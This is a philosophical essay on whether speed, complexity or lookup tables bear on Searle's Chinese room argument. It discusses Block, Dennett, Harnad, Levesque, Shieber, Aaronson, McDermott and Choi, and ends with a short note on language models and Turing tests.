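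The philosopher Ned Block described a crowd of this kind in 1978, two years before Searle's paper. In his example, every citizen of China has a list of phone numbers and calls them whenever his own phone rings. The calls follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in a person in pain. Block asked whether the whole population could be in pain when no member felt any. Most people find this hard to believe, but the example also clarifies his opponents' claim. The callers need not say anything to one another, so any mental states the crowd had would have to come from the pattern of calls.

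### Whether parallel connection makes a difference

Searle conceded that a large enough gym might have mental features that arise from its size and complexity, as whole brains have features that single neurons lack. He denied that these would have anything to do with computation, since a serial machine can compute whatever a parallel one can. He argued that if doing the computations does not by itself make the lone operator understand Chinese, doing the same computations does not by itself make the crowd understand it either.

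Whether this answer succeeds depends on which benefits of parallel connection remain when one person does all the work. Churchland and Churchland listed several of these benefits. A parallel network is fast because all the units in a layer work at once, so a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. It also stores each piece of information across many connections and keeps working when it loses a few of them.

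The lone operator loses the speed but largely keeps the other benefits, because they depend on the numbers in his rulebook. If damp destroyed a few scattered numbers, his answers would hardly change. However, he cannot reproduce a crowd's ability to carry on when one of its members falls ill.

The parts of a network can be richly connected, in the sense that each result depends on many others, even if one man works out the results in turn. The lone operator and his papers have this pattern of dependence as fully as the crowd in the gym does, so if that pattern is what matters, moving from the room to the gym gives neither side an advantage. The crowd also works simultaneously, which the operator does not, but a supporter of strong AI cannot appeal to this difference, because the same program can run with or without simultaneous activity.

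Churchland and Churchland could consistently say that simultaneous activity matters, since they were not defending strong AI as Searle defined it. But they did not discuss an operator who runs a neural network by hand. He would be following rules, as Searle requires, and the rules would describe the kind of system the Churchlands favoured.

### Layers of organisation and stored knowledge

Churchland and Churchland traced the brain's organisation from molecules a billionth of a metre across, through synapses, neurons and circuits, to a nervous system about a metre long. They thought that only research could establish how many of these levels an intelligent machine has to copy. As evidence that it need not copy the chemistry, they cited the engineer Carver Mead, who had built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea whose outputs closely resembled those of the natural organs. But they thought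 that even a faithful copy of one part was not enough without the organisation of the whole. They would not say that the silicon retina sees, because it has no brain to send its signals to.

Andy Clark agreed with Searle about Schank's restaurant program. But he thought brains and neural networks have what the encyclopedia quotes him as calling "variable and flexible substructures", which programs built from fixed rules lack. His claim is constitutive because it concerns what a system needs in order to understand. Someone who accepts it can therefore agree with Searle's verdict on a small program and reject it for a different kind of program.

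Language models only partly fit Dennett's picture of a many-layered program. Programmers don't write demons for jokes or scripts for pubs into them. The operator's instructions for the 7-billion-parameter model would fill a booklet, and the other 14,000 volumes of his rulebook would contain numbers. At the operator's level, the work is more of the same, one multiplication after another. If the model has anything like Dennett's demons, they are patterns that training produced in those numbers and that researchers have to discover afterwards.

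Stored knowledge is more plausibly necessary for understanding than a large number of parts. Someone who knew nothing about thirst, drink or wishes could not understand the joke about the Irishman, however clever they were. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs lacked the enormous background of unspoken knowledge that people rely on, and the ability to pick out what is relevant as circumstances change. Churchland and Churchland reported that later attempts to supply this knowledge made it harder for programs to pick out what was relevant, because the more knowledge a program contained, the longer it took to find the part it needed.

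Knowledge helps to determine what a system can understand, but only if the system is organised to use it. Turing guessed that a machine could do well in his test with a memory of about a billion bits, and noted that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained about twice as much. The encyclopaedia understands nothing, but a machine with half as much information might at least use it to answer a question, if it could retrieve the right piece and combine it with others.

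### The objection from the weather

Complexity cannot be enough for understanding, because the weather is complex and understands nothing. The atmosphere contains about 10<sup>44</sup> molecules, 10<sup>30</sup> times the number of connections in a brain. The molecules interact in parallel and form structures at many scales, from gusts that last seconds to jet streams that circle the Earth. A critic of Searle who says only that the room's program would be immensely complicated has given no better reason to expect understanding in the room than in a thunderstorm.

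The computers that forecast the weather run programs, even if, as a defender of strong AI might reply, the weather itself does not. Some of these programs contain more than a million lines of code, draw on vast numbers of measurements and run on thousands of processors at once. Few people think that they understand anything, and certainly none of them understands Chinese.

Most of the critics would accept all this, because they never claimed that the amount of complexity was enough. Dennett's program can explain the joke because of how it is organised. Some of its states correspond to the glass, the man's wishes and the interrogator's request. If the story changes, these states change too, which changes the explanation. The program can also be wrong about the glass and correct itself when the interrogator points this out. A thunderstorm's later states also depend on its earlier ones, but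 none of them can be wrong about anything.

A forecasting program is a harder case, because it does have states that correspond to pressure and wind, and they can be wrong. The critic has to say that its organisation is too narrow, because it cannot answer a question about a storm, connect storms with umbrellas or use what it has calculated for anything except the next calculation. That sounds reasonable, but it shows that the critic needs to specify what "the right organisation" means. If it means only whatever organisation produces understanding, the critic has explained nothing.

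According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Georges Rey proposed a "modest mind", a system that can perceive, draw inferences, make decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translate between a natural language and its own internal code. Rey stressed that his theory is about how a system produces its behaviour, and that he was not committed to saying that everything that passes the Turing test thinks. The weather can do almost none of the things on this list, and a forecasting program can do few of them. The original Chinese room cannot perceive and has no goals beyond conversation, so Rey could agree that it does not understand and still argue that a richer program could.

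Searle would say that an operator could follow the rules for all of this too, and that further abilities only give the operator more work. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the right organisation guarantees understanding or at least can produce it. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Shaffer argued in 2009 that there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation, and Donald Nute replied to him in 2011. If Shaffer is right, Searle was wrong to call it a logical truth that symbol manipulation cannot be enough for understanding. But strong AI requires that running the right program always produce understanding, and one possible world in which it does would not establish that.

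## The case that neither speed nor complexity produces understanding

Searle dismisses speed and complexity for the same reason. He thinks that a program consists of rules about the shapes of symbols, and that nobody can learn what the symbols mean from such rules, however many there are. He takes an example from Turing's early theory of computers, where an instruction might be to print a 0 on a tape, move one square to the left and erase a 1. A longer program contains more such instructions and a faster machine carries them out sooner, but neither change would help the machine, or a person doing its work, learn what the 0 stands for.

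Searle wrote that the computer's understanding is zero rather than partial, rejecting the idea that computers have made a start and need only improve. He later made the same point with an analogy to American football, in which the computer is "not playing that game" rather than stopped at the 40-yard line, short of the goal.

Searle accepts that a whole can have properties its parts lack. In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, he compared the mind to the liquidity of water, which results from the behaviour of molecules although no single molecule is liquid. His objection must therefore be specific to programs. Physicists can explain why many molecules together flow, but he saw nothing in the shapes of symbols that could explain why many of them together would mean something. He complained that no supporter of the systems reply had even begun to show how this could happen.

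### Simulation and duplication

Searle also distinguishes simulating a process from duplicating it. A program that simulates burning petrol will not move a car, and one that simulates digestion will not digest a pizza. He expects no thirst from a simulation of the part of the brain that produces thirst, even if it includes every synapse. Extra speed would not help either, since a computer that simulates tomorrow's storm in a few minutes still produces no rain.

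Computers perform some activities, however, rather than simulate them. In the 1982 exchange, Dennett gave the examples of programs that control an oil refinery or make out payroll checks. A computer connected to a refinery's valves actually controls the refinery. Speed matters here, because a computer that opens a valve a day late has failed to control the refinery. Searle's examples therefore leave open whether understanding is more like digesting a pizza or more like running a refinery. He groups it with digestion because he considers it a biological process, but his examples only illustrate that view and are not evidence for it.

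Chess seems to belong with the refinery, since a computer that plays chess really does win games. Searle discussed chess programs in a letter to The New York Review of Books about a March 1990 review by the biologist John Maynard Smith. He wrote that the programs succeeded by quickly scanning millions of positions, which no human player does. He thought this was as irrelevant to psychology as the speed of a pocket calculator, and added that motorcycles can outrun any sprinter. Maynard Smith agreed that success does not prove that a program works as a mind does. But he said he would be hard to persuade that a program had any psychological relevance if it did not succeed, and a program that is too slow for its task does not succeed.

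### If speed makes the difference

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle defined strong AI as the view that "all there is to having a mind is having a program". The operator and the computer run the same program, so a critic who says that only the fast computer understands Chinese gives up strong AI.

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, sharpened this dilemma. He replaced strong AI with *computationalism*, the view that mental states are simply computational states, which he thought many researchers actually hold. A computational state needs some machine but does not depend on that machine's physical details, so if one machine running a program lacks understanding, every machine running it does. Nobody can normally look into another mind, but a person can run the program himself and report what it is like. Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope". He argued that a computationalist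 who dismisses the operator as the wrong kind of machine has conceded that the physical details matter.

Dennett tried to avoid the dilemma by defining the "right program" as one that runs fast enough for its inputs. But a program's definition can include such a deadline in two ways, with different consequences for Searle's argument.

The deadline might be one of the instructions. The rulebook could require the operator to check a clock and, if more than two seconds have passed since the question arrived, to apologise and ask for it again. He would finish his first multiplication, see that he was late, and hand out an apology in Chinese that he could not read. He would have run the program correctly, and Searle could make the same argument about it that he made about the original.

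Alternatively, the deadline might be a condition on the machine, which must actually run fast enough. In that case the same instructions count as the right program on one machine and not on another, so the program is no longer just a set of instructions. Dennett was prepared to accept this. He doubted that programs are purely formal, and he mentioned lawsuits over whether two programs with different code count as the same program if they do the same job in the world. He argued that if details of the machine belong to the program, the program is not purely formal and may be patentable.

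Dennett can use the word "program" in this way, but he then defends a different thesis from the one Searle attacked. On his version, the brain's biology matters only because it provides enough speed, and any other material that is fast enough will do as well. Searle had concluded that an artificial mind would need causal powers that it could not get just by running a formal program. Dennett's condition is consistent with that conclusion, because he too requires a causal power beyond the program, the power to control a body quickly enough. He wrote that he and Searle disagree completely about which causal powers matter and why.

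Searle's wording gives Dennett some support. Searle often defined strong AI as the view that a system must have a mind if it runs the right program "with the right inputs and outputs". In a spoken conversation, a reply that arrives after 90,000 years is hardly the right output. Dennett's answer therefore abandons the strict thesis that a mind is just a program, but it is a fair reading of the looser thesis that a mind needs both the right program and suitable interaction with the world.

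The looser thesis still does not explain what is wrong with the Chinese room. Dennett was concerned with speed relative to the surroundings, and Searle's questions are written down, so they can wait. If the correspondents were immortal and content to receive one reply every 90,000 years, the operator would be fast enough. Dennett might still refuse to call the room a mind because it has no body to guide, but he could not object that it is slow. He would need the systems reply to maintain that the room understands its correspondents, and any objection he used to deny it would have to apply equally to a fast computer answering the same letters.

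### Harnad's objection to a sudden threshold

Harnad also described a cruder appeal to speed by some critics, who hold that computation sped up to the right rate "may make a phase transition into the mental", as water turns to steam when heated enough. He called this "merely an ad hoc speculation" and said the same of the idea that a program needs only the right degree of complexity.

A claim is ad hoc if somebody adds it to a theory only to protect the theory from an objection. The claim that water has a boiling point is not ad hoc, because physicists can explain the boiling point by the forces between molecules and predict that it will be lower on a mountain. Nobody has given a comparable reason why understanding should begin at a million operations a second rather than a thousand.

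Harnad's objection succeeds against anyone who says that the computer understands and the slow room does not, purely because of their speeds, without explaining why speed should have this effect. It also succeeds against anyone who expects understanding to appear in any sufficiently complicated program but cannot say what kind of complication is needed. These claims are ad hoc, but they could still be true. Harnad himself conceded that similar attempts to rescue the systems reply show that Searle's argument is not a proof.

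The objection does not apply to Paul and Patricia Churchland, whom Harnad cited as its targets. Their dark room already contains electromagnetic waves, so nothing else suddenly turns into light in their comparison. They also were not defending computationalism. *Thoughts as Activation Vectors in Recurrent Nets, or Concentric Epicenters, or...* (Harnad, 1995), a review of a later book by Paul Churchland, describes him as an explicit critic of purely computational models of the mind.

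The argument does not apply to Dennett either, who cared about speed for a practical reason that involved no critical threshold. It also does not affect critics who make only the evidential claim, because that claim is about what readers notice and requires no threshold for understanding.

Harnad was wrong to treat complexity like speed. Complexity belongs to the program, so a computationalist can appeal to it without admitting that the physical details of the machine matter. Dennett's program for explaining a joke is not ad hoc, because he said which parts it would need and why, and those parts would help to explain its answers even if Searle had never described his room. One can still doubt whether those parts would amount to understanding.

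### Searle and Dennett in The New York Review of Books

Searle and Dennett argued about the size of the program in June 1982, after Searle's review of *The Mind's I*. Searle had written in 1980 that he found it hard to believe that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. In their reflections, Hofstadter and Dennett misquoted this five times as "a few slips of paper". Searle thought their case depended on the mistake, because it made him seem to have forgotten how long the program would be. Dennett apologised but said that no other word of the reflections had to change, since "bits of paper" also makes the system sound small. He proposed that readers instead imagine a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

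Neither man could know how large a rulebook for fluent language would be. The Library of Congress has tens of millions of books, while the translation model with 7 billion parameters would fill about 14,000 volumes. Dennett's picture is more than a thousand times too large for that program, but it is closer to the truth than a few slips of paper.

Searle had told Dennett in a private letter that, however big the program, the man with his paper is "no different from man alone", because paper adds nothing to the powers of his brain. Dennett replied that nobody had claimed it did, only that the whole system has powers the man lacks. He compared this to enjoying a pizza, which a person does but no part of him does.

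Searle's published answer was better than the one in his letter because it addressed the whole system. He accepted that systems can have properties their parts lack, but argued that even a system as big as the Library of Congress has no way of attaching meanings to its symbols. His opponents think that symbols can get their meanings from the way a system uses them, and a very large system can use them in more ways than a small one. Searle's point that the symbols have no meaning to begin with does not show that they cannot acquire it this way.

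According to Dennett, Searle admitted in conversation that even a machine made of beer cans, if "suitably sped up and hooked up", could in principle match all the brain's powers of controlling a body. Searle confirmed this in his reply but still denied that such a machine would necessarily have mental states, so a faster machine could not settle their dispute.

Dennett asked what the brain's causal powers beyond controlling the body were supposed to do. He argued that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and that anything that can do everything a brain does to control a body is as good as a brain. If the further powers are physical, they must have physical effects that other people could in principle detect. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed by different means, which shows that two systems can behave alike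 and differ inside. But an engineer who opens the locomotives will find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, whereas Searle could not tell a neuroscientist what to look for inside a brain or a computer.

Searle and Dennett returned to the subject in 1995, when Searle reviewed *Consciousness Explained* in *The Mystery of Consciousness* (Searle, 1995). He took Dennett's objection to be that no man could convincingly carry out the program. Searle agreed that nobody could do so in real life, but he compared the room to Einstein's thought experiment about a traveller who flies to the nearest star at 90 percent of the speed of light. He wrote that the objection that we cannot build such a rocket is true but misses the point.

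This is a reasonable answer to the feasibility claim, but it does not answer Dennett's complaint that readers imagine too simple a program. A reader can accept that a thought experiment is impossible in practice and still picture it wrongly. In a letter to The New York Review of Books that December, Dennett accused Searle of misrepresenting the criticisms in his book.

Searle had also asked why Dennett would not say which of the three premises in the argument from axioms he rejected. Dennett replied that he had rejected all three in *Fast Thinking*. He had argued there that the right program, running on a suitably fast machine, is enough for *derived intentionality*, the kind of meaning that a map or road sign has, which depends on how people use it. Dennett thought that even human minds have no other kind, so Searle was right to guess that Dennett denied that minds have meanings in the sense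 Searle intended.

Dennett did not explain why derived intentionality should require a fast machine. A map has derived intentionality without running at all. If the beer-can machine registers a braking car eleven days late, its state might still be about the car, as a history book is about a battle.

### Causal powers without a test

Chalmers's parody about recipes and cakes works against Searle only if Searle confused a program on paper with a running one. Dennett did not think he had, and restated Searle's view as the claim that programming a machine cannot by itself give it the ability to produce mental states. The parody does not refute this version, but the version only covers what a system has *just because* it runs a program. It does not cover the machine's speed, which is a further physical fact about it.

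Searle later argued that whether an object runs a program depends on how an observer chooses to describe it, and so is not a physical fact. He wrote that the molecules in the wall behind him move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the steps of the word processor WordStar. A big enough wall would match any program, including any that a brain runs. If he were right, the complexity of a machine's program would also depend on the observer, and so could not explain why the machine understands.

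But Searle accepted that a stricter definition, under which a program's states have to cause one another in the right way, could probably exclude the wall. Unlike the wall, a computer running WordStar would have done something different if the user had pressed another key. Searle maintained that an observer still has to decide which states count as symbols. A critic can reply that which states cause which others, and how quickly, does not depend on what anyone calls those states.

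The most serious weakness in Searle's position is that he has no test for the causal powers he says understanding requires. He considers which systems have them an empirical question, and he has never claimed that only neurons could. He told Maynard Smith that aeroplanes do not need feathers but must overcome gravity, as birds do. He also compared an artificial brain to an electric engine, which must deliver as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. Engineers can measure lift and engine power, but nobody has a measure of the power to produce understanding. Maynard Smith asked what consciousness could depend on, if not the units in a system or their arrangement.

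Searle's best example of the kind of explanation he wanted was thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and the animal feels thirsty. This explains what produces thirst in animals with brains like ours, but not which features of the process another kind of system would have to share to feel thirst.

Speed could be one of those features. If brains cause understanding through unidentified processes, the rate of those processes might be essential, and a brain slowed down a million times might no longer understand. The Churchlands reported Searle's view that a slow thinker is still a thinker, but that view does not follow from his premises. His argument, if it works, shows that a program cannot produce a mind just by running faster. It does not settle whether any mind could work as slowly as the operator.

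The answer may depend on whether Searle's argument is about meaning or consciousness. Dennett thought it was about consciousness. Harnad, who accepts the core of the argument, agreed that its force depends on treating understanding as a conscious state, because the operator can report only what he is conscious of. Harnad saw little use in appealing to unconscious understanding. We can sometimes dial a telephone number that we cannot recall, but he would not say that someone who exchanged letters this way for a lifetime understood the language.

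Searle rejected this reading in December 1995. He wrote that the operator does not understand Chinese, consciously or unconsciously, because syntax is not enough for either. But the operator's own report cannot rule out unconscious understanding, so Searle has to rely there on his claim that symbols have no meaning in themselves. He illustrated that claim by reading the same Chinese characters as moves in a game of chess.

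The operator's slow pace doesn't seem to weaken Searle's argument if the argument is about meaning, but if it is about conscious experience, timing might matter for reasons such as Bennett's, whether or not syntax is enough for meaning.

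## Stored answers, computed answers and the limits set by complexity theory

Dennett's imaginary program works out its explanation of the joke from stored information about wishes, pubs and stout. Another program could give the same explanation by retrieving it from a lookup table where somebody had stored it. Most people think that retrieving a stored answer takes no understanding, so several of Searle's critics have tried to show that a rulebook for Chinese could not be such a table. Their arguments draw on *computational complexity*, the study of how the time or storage needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input.

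### A machine with every reply prepared

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. A huge team of programmers has listed every series of sentences that anyone could type in an hour, and kept those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types out the fourth.

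Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until somebody finds out that he is playing two grandmasters at once and passing each one's moves on to the other.

Block rejected the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He did not think an intelligent machine has to work as people do, and he allowed that a machine able to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here rather than its internal processes.

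Block also mentioned an English speaker who memorises replies in Chinese, much like Searle's operator. But a supporter of strong AI can accept everything Block says about the lookup table, because strong AI requires the *right* program, and the table may be the wrong one.

### Counting the conversations

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible sequences of 100 words. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so if the table had an entry for each sequence, every atom would have to store about 10<sup>320</sup> entries.

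The programmers could make the table smaller by leaving out gibberish, which accounts for most of the sequences. If each word of likely English carries about 5 bits of information, there are only about 10<sup>150</sup> plausible sequences of 100 words. The programmers could also list only what the interrogator says, since the machine's replies are already fixed. If the interrogator contributes half of the words, about 10<sup>75</sup> entries are enough, or one for every 100,000 atoms. But 100 words take only about half a minute to say, and an hour's talk at the same rate would need about 10<sup>9,000</sup> entries.

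Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a memorizing machine could sustain under the laws of physics. He assumed 5 bits per word and 200 words a minute, so each additional second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He also assumed that the machine could store one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, a density he considered a gross overestimate. Under these assumptions, a store the size of the universe would be large enough for a 37-second conversation.

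Such a store would be useless in practice, because an answer could take billions of years to arrive from its far side. If signals travel at the speed of light and the answer has to arrive during the test, the limit falls to 27 seconds. Making the store much smaller hardly changes the result:

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring signal time | 37 seconds |
| Largest store that signals can cross in time | 27 seconds |
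| Size of the Earth | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Block had anticipated this objection and estimated that an hour's test would involve 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, then even an imaginary machine with that capacity but no intelligence refutes the definition. He added that in a universe whose matter is infinitely divisible, the table might fit inside a human head.

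This is a good reply to someone defining intelligence, but not to someone who treats conversation as evidence of it, because evidence only has to be reliable in our universe. Shieber's result implies that anything that keeps up a long, unrestricted conversation here is doing more than retrieving whole replies, though what else it is doing remains open. Block suggested that a relatively small table, combined with a "bag of tricks" like those in Weizenbaum's program for imitating a psychiatrist, might do as well as most people in such a test.

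### The summation room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaced Chinese with a task whose rulebook he could write. The operator in his *summation room* cannot add. People pass him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to pass back the sums.

One possible book is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The operator uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and after twenty steps he copies out the number he finds. Levesque thought it obvious that the operator is not adding, even if he has memorized the book. But the book needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries. A book with only 10<sup>20</sup> entries would almost never contain the list he is given.

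Another book is as short as a pamphlet. It contains a table of the sums of any two digits, and instructions that amount to the following:

- Start with the rightmost digits of the twenty numbers and a running total of zero.
- Add the digits to the running total one at a time, using the table.
- Write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest to the next column on the left.
- Continue until all ten columns are done.

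The operator consults the small table 600 times. At ten seconds per lookup, this takes him an hour and forty minutes, so a real person could do it. Levesque argued that anyone who memorises this book has learned to add.

The size of the table does not distinguish the two books. Levesque described a third book, in which the operator uses a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. The operator still has to combine the device's answers, and Levesque counted this as adding, in a system where each "digit" has ten figures. The important point for him is that the method extends easily to longer lists. Someone who could only look up the sum of two ten-digit numbers in one step would not know how to add.

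Levesque concluded that no book that could exist would let a person do the sums in the summation room without adding. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than addition, so he thought it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone could fake it. If he is right, Searle is wrong to claim that an operator who memorised the book would still not understand Chinese.

### Whether the step from addition to Chinese holds

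Part of the argument does apply to the Chinese room. If a table for twenty numbers is too large, a table for Chinese is far too large, so any usable rulebook must contain methods for producing new answers. That alone does not refute Searle, because the operator he described in 1980 was already following a method that involved keeping and consulting notes. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) calls the Chinese room "an impossible scenario" because its lookup table would grow exponentially, but Searle never said the rulebook was a lookup table.

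The rest of Levesque's argument depends on his claim that any method which takes numbers apart, works on the pieces and reliably produces the right sum is a way of adding, however strange it looks. This is plausible because we identify addition by its results. Likewise, schoolchildren and computer programs may use quite different methods to multiply, but both are multiplying. To make the same argument about Chinese, Levesque needs the premise that any general method of producing good Chinese is a way of understanding it, which is what Searle denies.

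Levesque also conceded that someone who has memorised the pamphlet may never have heard of addition and need not connect his marks with counting. If we showed him three apples and then four more, the pamphlet would not help him work out that there were seven. He has a skill with marks on paper, which Levesque calls knowing how to add. Searle could reply that he always granted his operator a similar skill with Chinese characters, but nothing more.

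Levesque would answer that people often have an ability without knowing every description that fits it. If Bob speaks French and does not know that French is Alice's first language, he can speak Alice's first language without realising it. But Bob knows what his French sentences mean. The example shows that someone can lack a label for his ability, but the operator seems to lack much more than a label.

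### How tables and methods grow

The difference between the two books becomes clearer as the numbers get longer. For the sum of two numbers, a complete table and the method taught in schools compare as follows:

| Digits in each number | Entries in the table | Columns to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 |
| 10 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 |
| 50 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 50 |

The number of columns to add is proportional to the number of digits, *n*, and school multiplication takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Both grow *polynomially*, meaning as a fixed power of *n*. The table grows *exponentially*, because each additional digit multiplies its size by 100. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles the work of adding them but squares the size of the table.

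The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is especially useful in philosophy. A difference between *n* steps and 2*n* steps may depend on the details of a machine, while the difference between finite and infinite ignores much that people care about. The gap between polynomial and exponential growth lies between these extremes, so it is a less arbitrary place to draw a line than the critical speeds that Harnad mocked.

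Aaronson also suggested that complexity matters to what we mean by knowledge. Asking whether somebody knows Spanish means asking whether they have a method for answering a large range of questions, and he proposed adding "in a reasonable amount of time". The largest prime number known in 2011 was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. A simple program would eventually find the next prime, but nobody would say that we know that number, because we have no way to work out its digits as efficiently as those of the known prime.

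Slowing every step by the same factor does not change how fast a method's running time grows with the size of the input. An operator who takes 420 billion times as long as a computer over every step takes 420 billion times as long over the whole task, whatever its length. If the computer's method is polynomial, so is his. Making polynomial growth a condition of understanding therefore gives critics who think that speed matters no reason to deny that the slow room understands.

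Growth rates also do not determine how hard a task is at a particular size. A method that takes *n*<sup>100</sup> steps is polynomial, but it needs 10<sup>100</sup> steps for just ten digits, which is hopeless. Human conversations have limited lengths, and Aaronson himself doubted whether it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long ones.

### What efficiency might show about a mind

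The computer scientist Ian Parberry had already used complexity theory against Searle in *Knowledge, Understanding, and Computational Complexity* (1997). Aaronson lists him with Block, Levesque and Shieber among those who had asked how the resources needed to pass the Turing test grow with the test's length.

According to Aaronson, many critics think that Searle encourages readers to imagine something as simple as a giant table. They agree that the table would not understand its replies, but say it could not exist. A program small enough to exist would need ways to represent abstract ideas, to reason and to learn, all of which we expect to find in a mind. Without them, nobody could explain how it produces its replies with so little storage.

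Aaronson found this reply "extremely interesting" but declined to endorse it. If it is right, an exponentially large table has no mind, while a polynomial program that gives exactly the same answers has one *because* it is polynomial. He was reluctant to give a mathematical distinction so much metaphysical weight.

The critics can avoid this consequence by treating efficiency as evidence of understanding. A small program that converses well must be exploiting patterns in language and in the world, and that ability may be what matters. On this view, compactness does not create understanding, just as a short proof does not make its author intelligent. But the critics still have to explain why exploiting those patterns amounts to understanding.

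Aaronson himself used the table to argue that nobody can prove computers must fail the Turing test from the theory of what is computable *at all*. People judge one another to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, at most 10<sup>20</sup> bits by his generous estimate, and a finite table could cover every exchange of that length. A sceptic would instead have to claim that every successful program needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim and no prospect of a proof.

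Language models are evidence against the view that no efficient program could pass for human in conversation. For each new token, such a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic and compares the token with the earlier ones, so its total work grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test in which interrogators held five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5. When the researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time. A sceptic can answer that a longer test or more expert interrogators would expose the model.

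### McDermott's defence of the table

Most people on both sides assume that the table has no mind. McDermott (2013) challenged that assumption in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He thought readers compare a person with the trivial program that searches the table, when they should consider the table as a whole. His argument resembles the systems reply.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott supposed that researchers might one day have a computer model that explains how the human mind works, apart from conscious experience. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them. Applying such changes to the model automatically, again and again, could produce Block's table without anyone having to think up Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argued that we should attribute to this optimised version whatever mental states we attribute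 to the original model.

He also pointed out that the table would have to store the timing of its replies. Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that answered both instantly would be recognizable as a machine. He therefore imagined a table that lists a time for each character as well as the character itself, so that the machine would seem to be thinking when it was only waiting.

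McDermott's argument weakens Block's claim that all the machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, but it assumes that storing results in advance preserves mental states. This assumption seems harmless for a single result, since a woman who memorises that 8 times 7 is 56 still has a mind. But running the summation room's short method on every possible list and saving the sums would produce Levesque's impossible book. Someone who later looked up a sum in it would not seem to be adding, because whoever made the book had already done the adding.

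If McDermott is right, the argument from complexity also loses much of its value against Searle. Its supporters say that a compact program deserves credit that the table does not. If the table deserves the same credit, we cannot explain why a program understands by saying that it doesn't store its answers.

### Choi's definition of knowing

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, expressed the contrast between tables and methods as a formula. A system's *intelligence density* is log *N* divided by *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length in bits of its full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another.

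A table that covers every 100-word conversation has a density of about 10<sup>−400</sup> because its description is enormous. Choi estimated that the school method of multiplication needs a description of about 800 bits. For numbers of *n* digits, the method's density is about 6.6*n*/800, which is 0.08 for ten digits and 8 for a thousand. A system *knows* a domain if its description stays the same length while its independent outputs, and therefore its density, increase without limit.

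Choi intended this to cover correct outputs, but the formula does not measure correctness. He acknowledged that a system could score highly by generating an endless variety of wrong answers, and called such a system a "powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". Judging correctness requires a separate standard for the subject, which is easier to supply for arithmetic than for conversation.

The definition has an odd result for computer hardware. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers contains a row of nearly identical parts, one for each bit position, and each part passes a carry to the next. Longer numbers require more parts, so the circuit's description grows with the task. Choi therefore says that the circuit computes sums but does not *know* addition. Under the same definition, a program that uses one such part repeatedly does know it. Both follow the same rule for carrying and differ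 only in whether they copy the part or reuse it.

Choi's distinction matches the one complexity theorists make between a single program for inputs of every length and a separate circuit for each length. He has reason to care about it because a circuit fails on numbers longer than it was built for. But no real system handles numbers of every length. People forget, run out of paper and die, so each person encounters only finitely many questions in Chinese or arithmetic.

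Choi regards the limit as a convenient idealisation, and says that in practice an interrogator can ask questions too large for the system to have memorised. Block discussed a similar idealisation decades earlier. He accepted that people with unlimited memory who never got bored might be able to converse for ever, but argued that one must already have a theory of their internal mechanisms to say so. On either account, the mechanism distinguishes a person from a table that covers everything the person will ever hear, since their actual replies could be identical.

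Choi also argued that a finite rulebook for Chinese must contain methods, because there are infinitely many questions about arithmetic. This is not quite right. A native speaker would not multiply two 1,000-digit numbers, so the room could refuse too and still pass. Choi also does not need to appeal to infinity, because the count of 10<sup>400</sup> already rules out the table.

### Why a compact method may not be enough

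Choi believed that, in any domain with a standard for correct answers, his account refutes Searle's axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics. He treated meaning in such a domain as the right choice and order of operations. On intentionality, he offered a competing account rather than a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms. He also restricted his claims to knowing and left understanding to later work.

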